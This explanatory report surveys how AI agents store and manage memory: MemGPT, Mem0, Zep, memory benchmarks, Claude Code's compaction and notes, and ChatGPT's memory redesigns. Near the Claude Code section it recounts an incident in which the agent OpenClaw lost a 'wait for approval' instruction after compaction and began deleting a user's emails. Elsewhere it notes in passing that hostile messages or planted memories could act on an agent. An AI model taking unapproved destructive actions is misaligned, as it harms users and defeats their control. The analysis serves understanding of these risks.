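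However, believable answers aren't always accurate. Rajiv, a painter, had heard about a candidate in the local election but told the interviewer he hadn't followed it much. Tom remembered that he had to discuss the election at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the economist in the model's training data. The agents also passed information to one another. Over two days, the number who knew about the party rose from one to 13, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation. An error in one agent's memory could presumably spread the same way.

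### MemGPT's two levels of memory

In Smallville, fixed rules determined what text the model received. MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, gives the model more control over this. Its design is based on how an operating system moves data between working memory and disk, which lets a computer run programs that need more working memory than it has. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the working memory and databases serve as the disk.

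The main context has a read-only section of instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, called the working context, and a queue of recent messages. Outside it are recall storage, which keeps every message, and archival storage, which holds any other text. With GPT-4's original window of 8,192 tokens, and the thresholds that Packer and colleagues give as examples, a long chat proceeds as follows:

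1. The harness adds each message to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
2. When the context reaches 70% of the window, about 5,700 tokens, the harness inserts a warning. The model can then save what it considers important by calling functions that write to the working context or to archival storage.
3. When the window is full, the harness removes about 4,100 tokens of old messages from the queue. It has the model merge them with the previous summary, and puts the new summary at the front.
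4. If the model later needs the exact words, it calls a search function. The results arrive a page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.

The model makes each function call by writing it out as text. The harness checks the call, runs it and returns the result or an error message. The model can set a flag to request another turn immediately, so it can search several times before it replies. Timed events can also start it when no user is present. Nobody has to approve what it writes, and a sentence in the working context is part of every later prompt until the model changes it. One bad edit can therefore have a more lasting effect than one bad record in Smallville, which affects an agent only when it is retrieved into the prompt.

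The main test used chats that people had held over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For each chat, Packer and colleagues had a model write a question that only someone who had taken part could answer, and GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Model | With a summary of the chats | With MemGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

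The test's design favoured MemGPT. The models without it saw only a summary that had lost details, while MemGPT could search every message. The five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, so all of them would have fitted in GPT-4's window. The instructions also told MemGPT to give its best guess but told the other models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information. The test shows that searching a transcript is better than relying on a poor summary, but not that it is better than reading the whole transcript.

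A second experiment put all the data, 140 pairs of random codes, in the plain models' context. The models had to find the code paired with a given one and, if that code began another pair, keep following the chain. GPT-4's accuracy fell to zero once the chain had three further links, but MemGPT with GPT-4 could follow four because it looked up one link at a time. MemGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5 often failed to make enough lookups.

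The design depends on the model searching at the right times. When Packer and colleagues loaded Wikipedia into archival storage, MemGPT often stopped paging through the results before it reached the right document. Du describes a related failure, "memory blindness", in which the agent has archived a crucial fact but no longer has any indication that it exists.

MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts. Letta keeps the split between a small core memory and an archive. HiAgent, another successor, groups the record of a long task by subgoal. MemoryOS gives the model less control than MemGPT does, using fixed rules to move conversations from short-term to mid-term to long-term storage according to their age and how often the agent uses them. Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding agents keep much of their memory in ordinary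 files.

### Facts, dates and forgetting

Both early designs mainly store what happened. Suppose a user, Ana, tells an assistant in March that she lives in Porto, and in June that she has moved to Lisbon. A search for her address may return either message or both, and the model has to infer which address is current.

Mem0, a system from 2025, is designed to settle this when it writes the memory. As Omri and colleagues describe it, a language model rewrites each turn of the conversation as short, separate facts. The harness embeds each fact and finds the most similar ones already in the store. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one or deletes one. After Ana's June message, it would replace Porto with Lisbon. When she asks a question later, the harness only compares the question's embedding with those of a compact list of facts, and it doesn't call the language model until it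 needs an answer. But if Ana asks where she was living in April, the store may no longer contain that fact.

Zep, also from 2025, builds a graph with dates. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model extracts people, places and things from each message, then links them in triples such as "Ana, LIVES_IN, Porto". Each link can carry the dates when it was created and when it stopped being valid. Zep also keeps the original messages and groups related items into communities. Its search combines keywords and embeddings, then follows links from the first results, so a question about Ana's colleagues can lead from her to her employer and then to the other people who work there. Wu and colleagues recommend marking old facts as invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves history but means that correcting a record doesn't remove the old information.

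Forgetting is a separate problem because many memories become useless without being contradicted. The recency score in Generative Agents ranks old memories lower but never deletes them. MemoryBank adjusts the strength of each memory using a forgetting curve from psychology, so old and rarely retrieved memories are forgotten first. None of the ten systems that Omri and colleagues tested prunes its store by default, although Mem0 can delete a fact that a new one contradicts. After a million tokens of one user's history, Mem0's store took up about 12 megabytes. HippoRAG v2, which indexes passages, entities and facts separately, used about 62. Disk space costs little, but the agent can still act on every old record it keeps.

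### What the benchmarks ask

Three sets of tests recur in comparisons of these systems, and Wu and colleagues used all three. LoCoMo contains ten conversations between two people, which average 27 sessions, 588 turns and 199 questions each. Answering a question may require information from one session or several. Some questions depend on dates, such as when Caroline went to a support group, and some require general knowledge as well as information from the conversation.

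LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each question comes with its own chat history, which averages 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. The questions test whether a system can recall a detail that either side mentioned, apply the user's preferences, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, and detect that a fact has changed.

Both benchmarks test agents with questions about a finished record. *MemoryArena* (2026) instead tests whether an agent can use what it learned in one session to act in the next. Its tasks average about seven subtasks, each of which may depend on earlier ones. In one type, the agent plans a trip for one traveller and then for others who want to join some of the first traveller's activities. In the other types, it buys products that must work together, searches the web under a growing list of conditions, or solves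 research-level problems in mathematics and physics whose later steps use earlier results. Senior researchers spent eight to ten hours constructing each mathematics or physics task.

### Which systems did best

Wu and colleagues ran 12 memory systems with the same embedding model and the same language model, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows seven of them, including MemTree, which stores messages under a tree of increasingly general summaries.

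| System | LoCoMo, answers judged correct | LongMemEval, word overlap out of 100 | MemoryArena, average share of tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zep | 77.8% | – | 12.5% |
| MemTree | 72.9% | 41.2 | 9.0% |
| MemoryBank | 67.2% | 33.0 | 11.6% |
| MemoryOS | 64.4% | 41.0 | 6.5% |
| Mem0 | 62.9% | 34.2 | 9.1% |
| Mem0, graph version | 58.6% | 35.0 | 5.5% |
| MemGPT | 49.7% | 30.4 | 8.7% |

The LongMemEval column gives F1 scores, which are an imperfect guide to accuracy because they measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. Wu and colleagues show that the wrong date "8 May 2023" scores 67 when the right answer is 7 May, while a full sentence with the right date scores 38. They shortened all the answers before scoring to reduce this problem, but a wrong date can still score well.

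MemGPT scored low on the LoCoMo benchmark partly because a small model was running it. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, MemGPT's score rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, while Zep's rose only from 77.8% to 80.8%.

Extracting facts also loses information. On LongMemEval's questions about things the assistant had said, MemoryOS, which archives the messages, scored 66.7, while Mem0 scored 47.8 and its graph version 22.9. The graph raised Mem0's score on LongMemEval's questions about time from 29.7 to 35.5, but the two versions were nearly level in accuracy on LoCoMo's questions about time. Wu and colleagues also built their own system, which combines a tree with several levels of storage. Replacing the tree with a graph like Zep's barely changed the system's F1 score on LoCoMo's questions about time and lowered its overall score from 43.4 to 40.6. Dated links are a sensible way to handle changing facts,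 but they brought only a small gain in these tests.

Wu and colleagues varied LongMemEval's histories from half to twice their normal length, and nearly every system did worse with longer histories. Scores fell most sharply on questions about facts that had changed, since a longer history contains more outdated versions of them. Most systems also did better when the evidence came late in the history. On questions about details the user had mentioned, MemTree scored 71.5 with late evidence and 59.0 with early evidence.

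No system completed any of MemoryArena's shopping or travel tasks, so the ranking depends on the other task types. Zep's lead over the runner-up, MemGAS, amounts to one physics problem out of 20. The small model may well be what limits the scores. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with another small model, Qwen3-8B, and every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. These results can't show how a frontier model would perform with the same memories.

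### Memory systems against the full history

Wu and colleagues' comparison includes no run that supplies the full history, so it doesn't show whether any of these systems would do better than that. The omission is important because a million-token window could hold an average LongMemEval history several times over.

Omri and colleagues compared memory systems with reading the full history, using five LongMemEval histories of about 360,000 tokens each and 60 questions per history. With GPT-4.1 mini, a query took about 38 seconds when the model read everything and less than 0.1 seconds with Mem0, excluding the time needed to build the memory. They report that most memory systems were at least as accurate as reading the full history. This accuracy result is hard to generalise because GPT-4.1 mini is an older and smaller model, and newer ones find facts in long texts more reliably. With Hamilton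 and colleagues' machine manuals, reading everything gave more correct answers than searching.

Building the memory took most of the computation in most systems that use a language model to write it. Omri and colleagues ran nine systems on the five histories with Qwen3-32B on a single processor, and measured the total computation for building the memories and answering all 300 questions.

| System | Correct | Time | Calls to models | Energy | Energy per correct answer |
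|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 keyword search | 47.0% | 16 min | 300 | 0.16 kWh | 4 kJ |
| Embedding search | 39.8% | 14 min | 610 | 0.14 kWh | 4 kJ |
| Mem0 | 32.0% | 4.0 h | 4,538 | 1.36 kWh | 51 kJ |
| Letta | 27.7% | 14.4 h | 18,394 | 4.29 kWh | 186 kJ |

Building Mem0's memory of a single history took 1,050 kilojoules, whereas BM25 used about 1.9 kilojoules per question, nearly all of it for answering. Even if Mem0 used no energy to answer questions, a user would have to ask more than 500 about the same history before Mem0 used less energy in total than BM25. Letta's resource use also grows faster than the history does, because the model has to check each new item against a growing store.

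Keyword search had some advantages here. Many questions in such benchmarks reward exact matches, and Omri and colleagues found that its lead shrank or disappeared on harder kinds of tasks. Letta relies on the model to make good function calls, and the researchers had to cap the number because small models repeated the same call hundreds of times. The result still matters for limiting what an agent can write into its own memory, because a searchable transcript that the agent couldn't rewrite did better in this test than two systems in which a model chose and edited the memories. The transcript is still persistent memory, though, and a hostile message in it would be as easy to find as any other.

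Saving memories slowly can also leave an agent with outdated information. Omri and colleagues replayed MemoryArena's physics tasks, starting a new session every five seconds. BM25 saved a session in about a millisecond, but Mem0 took around ten seconds, and some writes by the slower systems took more than 100 seconds. An operator of a slow system has to either delay each session until the previous one's memories are saved or let the agent start without them.

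## Claude Code and the handling of context in long tasks

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer starts it in a project's folder and describes a job. The model then searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it considers the job done. Much of the difficulty in managing its context arises within a single session, because a long job produces more text than the model can hold or use well.

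Suppose a programmer gives Claude Code a list of 60 bugs in the login system of a large web application and tells it in the chat not to change the table of user accounts without asking her. Whether the model still has that instruction in its context by the afternoon depends on how the harness manages the context.

### Standing instruction files

Each session starts with a fresh context. The harness first loads files named CLAUDE.md, where people write what they would otherwise explain every time, such as how to run the tests. According to Anthropic, the harness combines the files from the working folder, every folder above it, the programmer's own settings and her organisation's settings. No file overrides another, so if two conflict, the model may follow either. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when the model opens something there. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, the harness can load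 AGENTS.md, the equivalent file for other coding agents.

The harness sends these instructions as a message from the user. A trace in *Claude Code Demystified* shows that the harness also adds a preface, which states that the instructions override the model's default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. But Anthropic tells users that the files are "context, not enforced configuration" and that it can't guarantee compliance, especially with vague instructions. It recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably.

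The programmer needs a permission rule or a hook to block an action regardless of what the model does. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each edit. She could put her restriction in the chat, in CLAUDE.md or in a permission rule, but the harness would enforce only the rule.

### Searching files on demand

The application's code is too long to load in full. The factory's assistant would have indexed it in a vector database, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a search that uses ordinary tools. The model searches file names and contents, opens what looks relevant, and follows references from there. In one sample session, the user reports an error that appears after the application renews a login. The model opens the main login file, follows an import to a second file, reads two more, and searches the whole project for "refreshToken".

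This suits code, where a function's exact name usually appears wherever the function is used. It also avoids updating an index after every edit. The drawback is that everything the model opens stays in the context.

### A token budget

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for that sample session. The skills in the first row are saved instructions for particular kinds of work.

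| What enters the context | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harness instructions, details of the computer, lists of tools and skills | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Two standing instruction files | 2,120 | 7,170 |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 | 7,850 |
| First request, four code files, search results, two rules about those files | 8,215 | 16,065 |
| The model's analysis, edits, test output and report | 3,620 | 19,685 |
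| A second, smaller fix, and saving the changes | 2,540 | 22,225 |

The user's two requests account for 85 of these tokens. The context may fill faster in a real session, because on recent models Anthropic also keeps the model's earlier reasoning there by default.

If each of the 60 bugs takes as many tokens as the first fix in the sample, the context grows by 11,835 tokens per bug. The harness starts compaction before the context overflows. The exact threshold depends on the model and settings, and a user can lower it. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a software vendor's guide, puts the threshold at roughly 967,000 tokens for models with a million-token window, which leaves 33,000 in reserve. With the same reserve, the threshold for a 200,000-token window would be 167,000.

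| Window | Compaction starts at | During bug number |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200,000 | 167,000 | 14 |
| 1,000,000, with the threshold lowered by the user | 500,000 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 967,000 | 82 |

Both window sizes are still in use. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the setting "sonnet" selects Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. The first has a window of a million tokens, and the second has 200,000.

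Other harnesses work similarly but set the threshold differently. Docker's general-purpose agent compacts at 90% of the window by default. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, assumes a context window of a million tokens when users connect certain models of their own. According to a reply in its forum thread *Custom Models Set The Context Window to 1M*, if such a model accepts only 200,000 to 272,000 tokens, the provider rejects the request before compaction starts, and the chat stalls. Claude Code can also assume the wrong window size when a company routes its requests through an intermediary, and Anthropic provides a setting to correct the size.

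### Clearing old tool results

Most of what fills the context is material the model has already used. Isabella He (2026) measured this in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to compare eight organisms used in ageing research. It read eight invented review articles of about 41,000 tokens each in two batches, taking notes after each batch. Without context management, the final call contained 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from the articles.

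The remedy that takes the least compute is to delete old tool results, which are the file contents, search results and program output returned by the agent's actions. In Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server does this before the prompt reaches the model. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. It replaces each older result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the model can see that it opened a file and can open it again. Claude Code also discards bulky tool output before it resorts to summarizing, according to Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, which is based on reverse engineering rather than Anthropic's documentation.

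The tutorial's clearing run had a threshold of 30,000 tokens and kept the last four results. The context still reached 173,137 tokens because four articles come to about 164,000. A low threshold has little effect if the results kept are very large. The agent also recorded two empty notes before it wrote a proper one for the second batch, though a single run can't show whether clearing caused this. The tutorial doesn't compare the quality of the final reviews.

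*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, compared ways of handling context in agents repairing real software bugs. Hiding old tool output roughly halved the cost compared with keeping everything. With the open model Qwen3-Coder 480B, it also raised the share of bugs fixed from 53.8% to 54.8%. Having a model summarise the history did no better overall than hiding old output, and cost more.

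### Prompt caching

Clearing text from the context can take more computation than it saves, because the server can reuse its cached keys and values only up to the first change. Each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so if a word near the beginning changes, the server has to recompute everything after it. Adding text at the end of a context therefore takes less computation than editing the middle.

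When a session with Claude Fable 5.1 has reached 300,000 tokens, rereading all of it from the cache costs 7.5 cents, at $0.25 per million tokens. If the harness deletes a 40,000-token result that began 10,000 tokens into the context, the first 10,000 tokens are still cached, but the remaining 250,000 have to be processed again at the full price of $10 per million, which comes to $2.50. Each later call is only one cent cheaper, so the deletion takes about 240 calls to pay for itself, even before any charge for storing the new cache.

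Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum number of tokens that each clearing must remove, so that one large deletion invalidates the cache once instead of ten small ones invalidating it ten times. Compaction also invalidates the cache, but it leaves little text to process again. At full price, processing a new context of 10,000 tokens has a one-time cost of 10 cents.

Caches also expire when nobody uses them. *Claude Code Memory*, an independent guide, reports that the harness compacts a session of more than 200,000 tokens after about 54 minutes of inactivity, just before its cache expires. Otherwise, the first call after a longer break would cost at least $2 at Fable 5.1's full price. But a break can therefore trigger compaction in a session that is far below its limit.

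### Compaction, and what it can lose

According to Anthropic, the summary that replaces the conversation is meant to keep the user's requests, key technical concepts, the files involved, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks, and the current work. It omits the full tool output and intermediate reasoning.

The harness also reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md and the agent's saved notes from disk. Anthropic explains that the harness rereads up to five files that the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified, but for a file over 5,000 tokens it inserts only the file's location. Instructions from a subfolder's CLAUDE.md and rules tied to particular files return only when the model next opens a file they apply to.

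In He's tutorial, compaction started when the second batch of articles arrived, and produced a summary of 2,783 tokens. She checked it for six facts and found the three that were central to the task, such as which vertebrate in the study has the shortest life, but none of the three from tables in the appendices. The check was crude because it only searched for strings such as "18" and "60", which could have matched unrelated numbers. The tutorial also reports that compaction held the context to a peak of 169,164 tokens, but that figure excludes the request that triggered compaction, which must have contained about 333,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would have had to compact sooner.

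Losing a restriction is more dangerous than losing a table entry, because the agent can look up the entry again but nothing prompts it to look for the restriction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. The programmer's sentence about the accounts table is not in that file, so if the summary describes the bugs carefully but omits her condition, the model has no reason to ask before changing the table.

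Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a case of this kind in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to delete or archive but do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The diagnosis is her own, and OpenClaw is a different harness from Claude Code, but the mechanism is the one in Anthropic's warning.

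Repeated compaction adds to the risk because each new summary is based partly on the last one. After the first compaction, the programmer's session might restart at about 35,000 tokens, counting the standing instructions, a summary and five reloaded files. On a 200,000-token window, the harness would then compact again after about every 11 bugs, or five times in the whole job. If each summary had a 90% chance of preserving her restriction, the restriction would have a 59% chance of surviving all five.

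Users can influence what the summary keeps by adding compaction instructions to CLAUDE.md, or by starting compaction themselves and naming a subject to focus on. Developers who use Anthropic's API directly can write their own summarising prompt, but it replaces the default entirely, so a prompt that mentions only code may lose other information that the default would have kept. After compaction, the model continues from the summary, but the harness saves the full transcript on the user's computer, so the user can return to an earlier point.

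### Notes for later sessions

Compaction keeps one session going. To keep information across sessions, Claude Code has auto memory, which lets the model write notes to itself. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, the state of ongoing work, and where to find outside information. The model is meant to skip anything it could work out from the code.

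The notes are plain text files in a folder for each project. At the start of a session, the harness loads only an index file, up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. If the index grows past the limit, the harness prompts the model to shorten it and leaves out the excess at the next start. As in MemGPT, the model chooses what to save, and nobody has to approve it. Whether an agent's own notes cause harm has to be tested by experiment, but the user can at least read, edit or delete every file.

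Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. Switching it off stops the notes, but CLAUDE.md files still load, the user can still resume an old transcript, and any comments or documents the agent wrote in the project remain. The harness eventually deletes old transcripts but keeps memory notes until someone removes them.

Developers who build their own agents can get a similar function from Anthropic's memory tool. It gives the model six commands for viewing, creating, editing, renaming and deleting files in a memory folder. The model also automatically receives an instruction to check that folder before doing anything else. The developer's software carries out the commands, so the developer controls where the files are stored and how long they are kept.

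He tested this tool over two sessions. In the first, the agent read four of the articles and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. In the second, it had to compare all eight organisms. With the note, the agent read only the other four articles, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. With an empty memory folder, it read all eight and reached 333,977. Across all calls in the second session, the agent took in about 525,000 tokens with the note and 1.18 million without it. The tutorial doesn't report whether the two comparisons were equally good, and the agent with the note had no appendix tables for half of the organisms unless it reopened those articles.

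Anthropic published test results when it released context editing and the memory tool in September 2025. On its internal set of search tasks, clearing alone improved performance by 29%, and clearing combined with memory improved it by 39%. Most of the gain came from clearing, and adding memory improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone. In a separate test of 100 rounds of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exceeded the context window. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the performance gains are relative, so a 39% gain could be a rise from 20% to 28% of tasks or from 60% to 83%.

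### Subagents that return a summary

An agent can also keep material out of its context by giving part of the job to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own context. In Anthropic's sample session, the main agent asks a subagent to find out how the application handles expired sessions. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of code and returns a 420-token report, which is all the main agent receives.

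Using a subagent saves space in the main context but doesn't necessarily save tokens overall. The subagent also has to load its own instructions, another copy of CLAUDE.md, a list of tools and a description of the task, 3,790 tokens in all. The main agent can't see which files the subagent misread or overlooked unless it opens them itself.

Restrictions can also fail to reach subagents. An ordinary subagent starts without the conversation's history, so it receives the programmer's condition about the accounts table only if the main agent includes it in the task. A condition in CLAUDE.md would normally reach a subagent, but two built-in subagents, for exploring and planning, skip that file to save space. A user can instead create a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, but this saves less space.

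### Why a larger window does not settle the matter

Without compaction, the session would end at about 718,000 tokens, so all 60 bugs would fit in a million-token window. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, one customer reports using fewer tokens overall after raising its agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens. That is plausible because an agent that loses information has to find it again. But Anthropic selected the testimonial for a product announcement, and text that fits in the window may still be too long for the model to use reliably.

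Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Lost in the Middle*, an early and influential paper. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions and gave it 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The model was right 75.8% of the time when that passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no passages, the model scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

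Models improved greatly over the next two years, but the effect of length remained. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by lengthening simple tasks without making them harder. In one experiment, models answered LongMemEval questions markedly better from only the relevant parts of a history, about 300 tokens, than from the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and answer were less similar in wording and meaning. The researchers worked at Chroma, which sells a vector database and so benefits if customers prefer short contexts, but the effect matches what Anthropic concedes about its own models.

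Results from 2026 show fast progress on a harder test, MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 76% at a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may well do better. The test measures whether a model can find a passage when asked for it, not whether an agent still obeys a restriction it received 600,000 tokens earlier.

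A full window is also expensive, even with caching. Each call to Fable 5.1 costs about 18 cents for cached input at 718,000 tokens, compared with 2.5 cents at 100,000, and an agent may make hundreds of calls a day.

A longer job would still reach the limit. The harness would then have to summarise 967,000 tokens, and a restriction the programmer added at midday may be a single sentence near the middle. A lower threshold gives the model less text to summarise at a time, but the session is then summarised more often, and each summary could omit that sentence.

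## ChatGPT's memory of its users, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, keeps notes about its users, whereas Claude Code's notes mostly concern a project and sit in files that the programmer can open. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom have talked to it for years, so many of its notes go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes the three memory designs the company has used since 2024 and the faults that led it to change the first two.

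### Saved memories

The first design, launched in April 2024, was a list that the model added to during chats. The model relied on strong cues from the user, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so it might not record a trip mentioned only in passing. OpenAI stored the list separately from the chats, and users could view it and delete entries in the settings.

A saved memory could affect a later chat only if the harness put it in the prompt. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises using saved memories for anything users want ChatGPT to "always keep in mind". This suggests the harness supplies the list routinely instead of searching it for each question.

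OpenAI found two main faults: the system kept only what it had written down, and those entries went out of date. In one of the company's examples, a user who lives in California asks for a dinner recommendation while visiting Singapore. After returning home, she asks for takeaway that is still open. ChatGPT works out that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery there. Entries could also conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Users had to find and fix such entries themselves.

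### The first background process

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws memories from the user's chat history without the user having to ask. During a chat, a model is unlikely to compare a remark with one from three months earlier, but a process that reads many chats together can detect that the two conflict. Reflection in Generative Agents worked on a similar principle.

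ChatGPT now had two kinds of memory, each with its own switch. Entries on the saved list stayed the same until someone changed them, while the information drawn from chat history changed as ChatGPT updated it. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, sets no separate storage limit on the history that ChatGPT can refer to. ChatGPT searches that history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer.

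According to OpenAI, the first version of dreaming made answers much more personal but was never good enough to work alone, so ChatGPT still depended on the saved list, with its stale entries. Dreaming also took too much computation for OpenAI to offer free users a version that met its standard. The process has to read and rewrite a user's history even if she never asks a question that depends on it.

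### Dreaming without the saved list

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to release a rebuilt version of ChatGPT's memory, called Dreaming V3, to paying users in the United States. Free users and other countries were to follow within weeks. The background process now maintains the memory by itself, though some users can switch back to the older saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI cut the computation needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level, and doubled the memory capacity of its Plus and Pro plans.

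OpenAI illustrates the new design with a planned trip. Before the user leaves, her memory contains "You're going to Singapore in July". When the trip ends, the process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near her home. This is harder than replacing Ana's old address in Mem0, where her message about moving to Lisbon prompts the correction. Here the sentence becomes false because time passes, and the user may say nothing new. The process presumably also has to treat the trip as taken. If she cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the updated memory could record a trip that never happened.

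OpenAI says that, besides chats, the memory can draw on files the user has stored in ChatGPT, her standing instructions, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on her plan and region. An optional Mac feature, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date to August, adds a record of what she does in selected apps and websites.

*Dreaming* describes a synthesised "memory state" that supplies context to new conversations, but it does not explain how the harness selects from that state or how much it puts in the prompt. ChatGPT may use remembered details in the prompt, such as a person's location or diet, to write a web search query, which sends those details outside the conversation.

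Some users preferred the old list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. The complaint has some merit as a point about oversight, because a user can check a list of sentences she dictated fairly quickly but has to keep rereading a profile that a model rewrites in the background.

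### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested each design on three abilities, the first of which is recalling facts. In an illustrative example, a user who has discussed her underwater camera asks what she needs to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT lists types of equipment and leaves her to check compatibility. With memory, it names a flash trigger for her camera's housing and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both of her flashes.

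The second test is whether ChatGPT follows preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to someone who once said she was vegetarian. The third is whether it answers correctly when the right answer has changed over time.

| Ability | Saved memories, 2024 | Saved memories with the first dreaming, 2025 | Rebuilt dreaming, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
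| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reports all of these figures except the 2025 score for preferences, which comes from Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Neowin also reports the two later recall scores, and they match The Decoder's. Neither outlet ran the tests itself.

From 2025 to 2026, ChatGPT improved most at staying current, gaining 22.9 percentage points, which fits the purpose of the redesign. It still failed about one in six recall questions and one in four questions about changed circumstances.

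OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the results call for caution. The text of the announcement describes the kinds of prompt but not how many there were or how OpenAI graded the answers. It doesn't specify whether the same model answered under all three designs, so part of the gain may come from better models. It also reports no score for ChatGPT without any memory, which would sometimes suggest a vegetarian meal by chance, and no results from independent benchmarks of similar abilities, such as LongMemEval.

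The tests also don't measure harm. The recall test measures whether an answer uses the relevant facts correctly, not how often ChatGPT mentions a bereavement in an unrelated chat, stores something false, or acts on a memory that an attacker planted. The second test may catch some unwelcome reminders, because OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences. But a memory system could improve on all three scores and still become easier to attack.

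### What users can see and switch off

The main control is the memory summary, a page that describes what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers. A user can correct the summary by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change, or can select "Don't mention this again". This option only makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information, and leaves the original chat or file in place. Below some answers, ChatGPT also shows Sources, such as a past chat or an email that contributed to the answer.

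OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response. Users therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten a subject just because their summary doesn't mention it.

Since 12 June 2026 the page has also offered "Delete and turn off memory", which erases the remembered information shown in the summary and stops ChatGPT from using memory. The user's past chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Even while memory is off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations to respond more safely in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations.

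A user can keep a single conversation out of her history by opening a Temporary Chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, she must choose one of two modes before her first message. A personalized chat can use her existing memories, standing instructions and plugins, while an unpersonalized one uses none of them. Neither mode creates new memories. Before OpenAI introduced this choice in August 2026, Temporary Chats never used memories, so someone who relies on older advice may now pick a mode that does.

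An unpersonalized Temporary Chat is the closest ChatGPT comes to an assistant without persistent memory, although the exception for high-risk situations still applies. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat, which ChatGPT may use to personalize later answers.

People can also keep one subject separate from the rest. With project-only memory, the chats in a project can draw on one another but not on anything outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them. Locked chats, added in October 2026, can use regular memory, but new messages in them don't personalise other chats. OpenAI disables the improved memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated company workspaces, and tells those customers not to enter patients' health information if they enable it.

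### Why a deleted chat can leave a memory

Suppose a user mentions in a chat that she is looking for a new job, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. She later deletes the chat because she shares her computer with a colleague. The memory can remain because OpenAI stores it separately from the chat. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it warned that users have to delete the memory itself.

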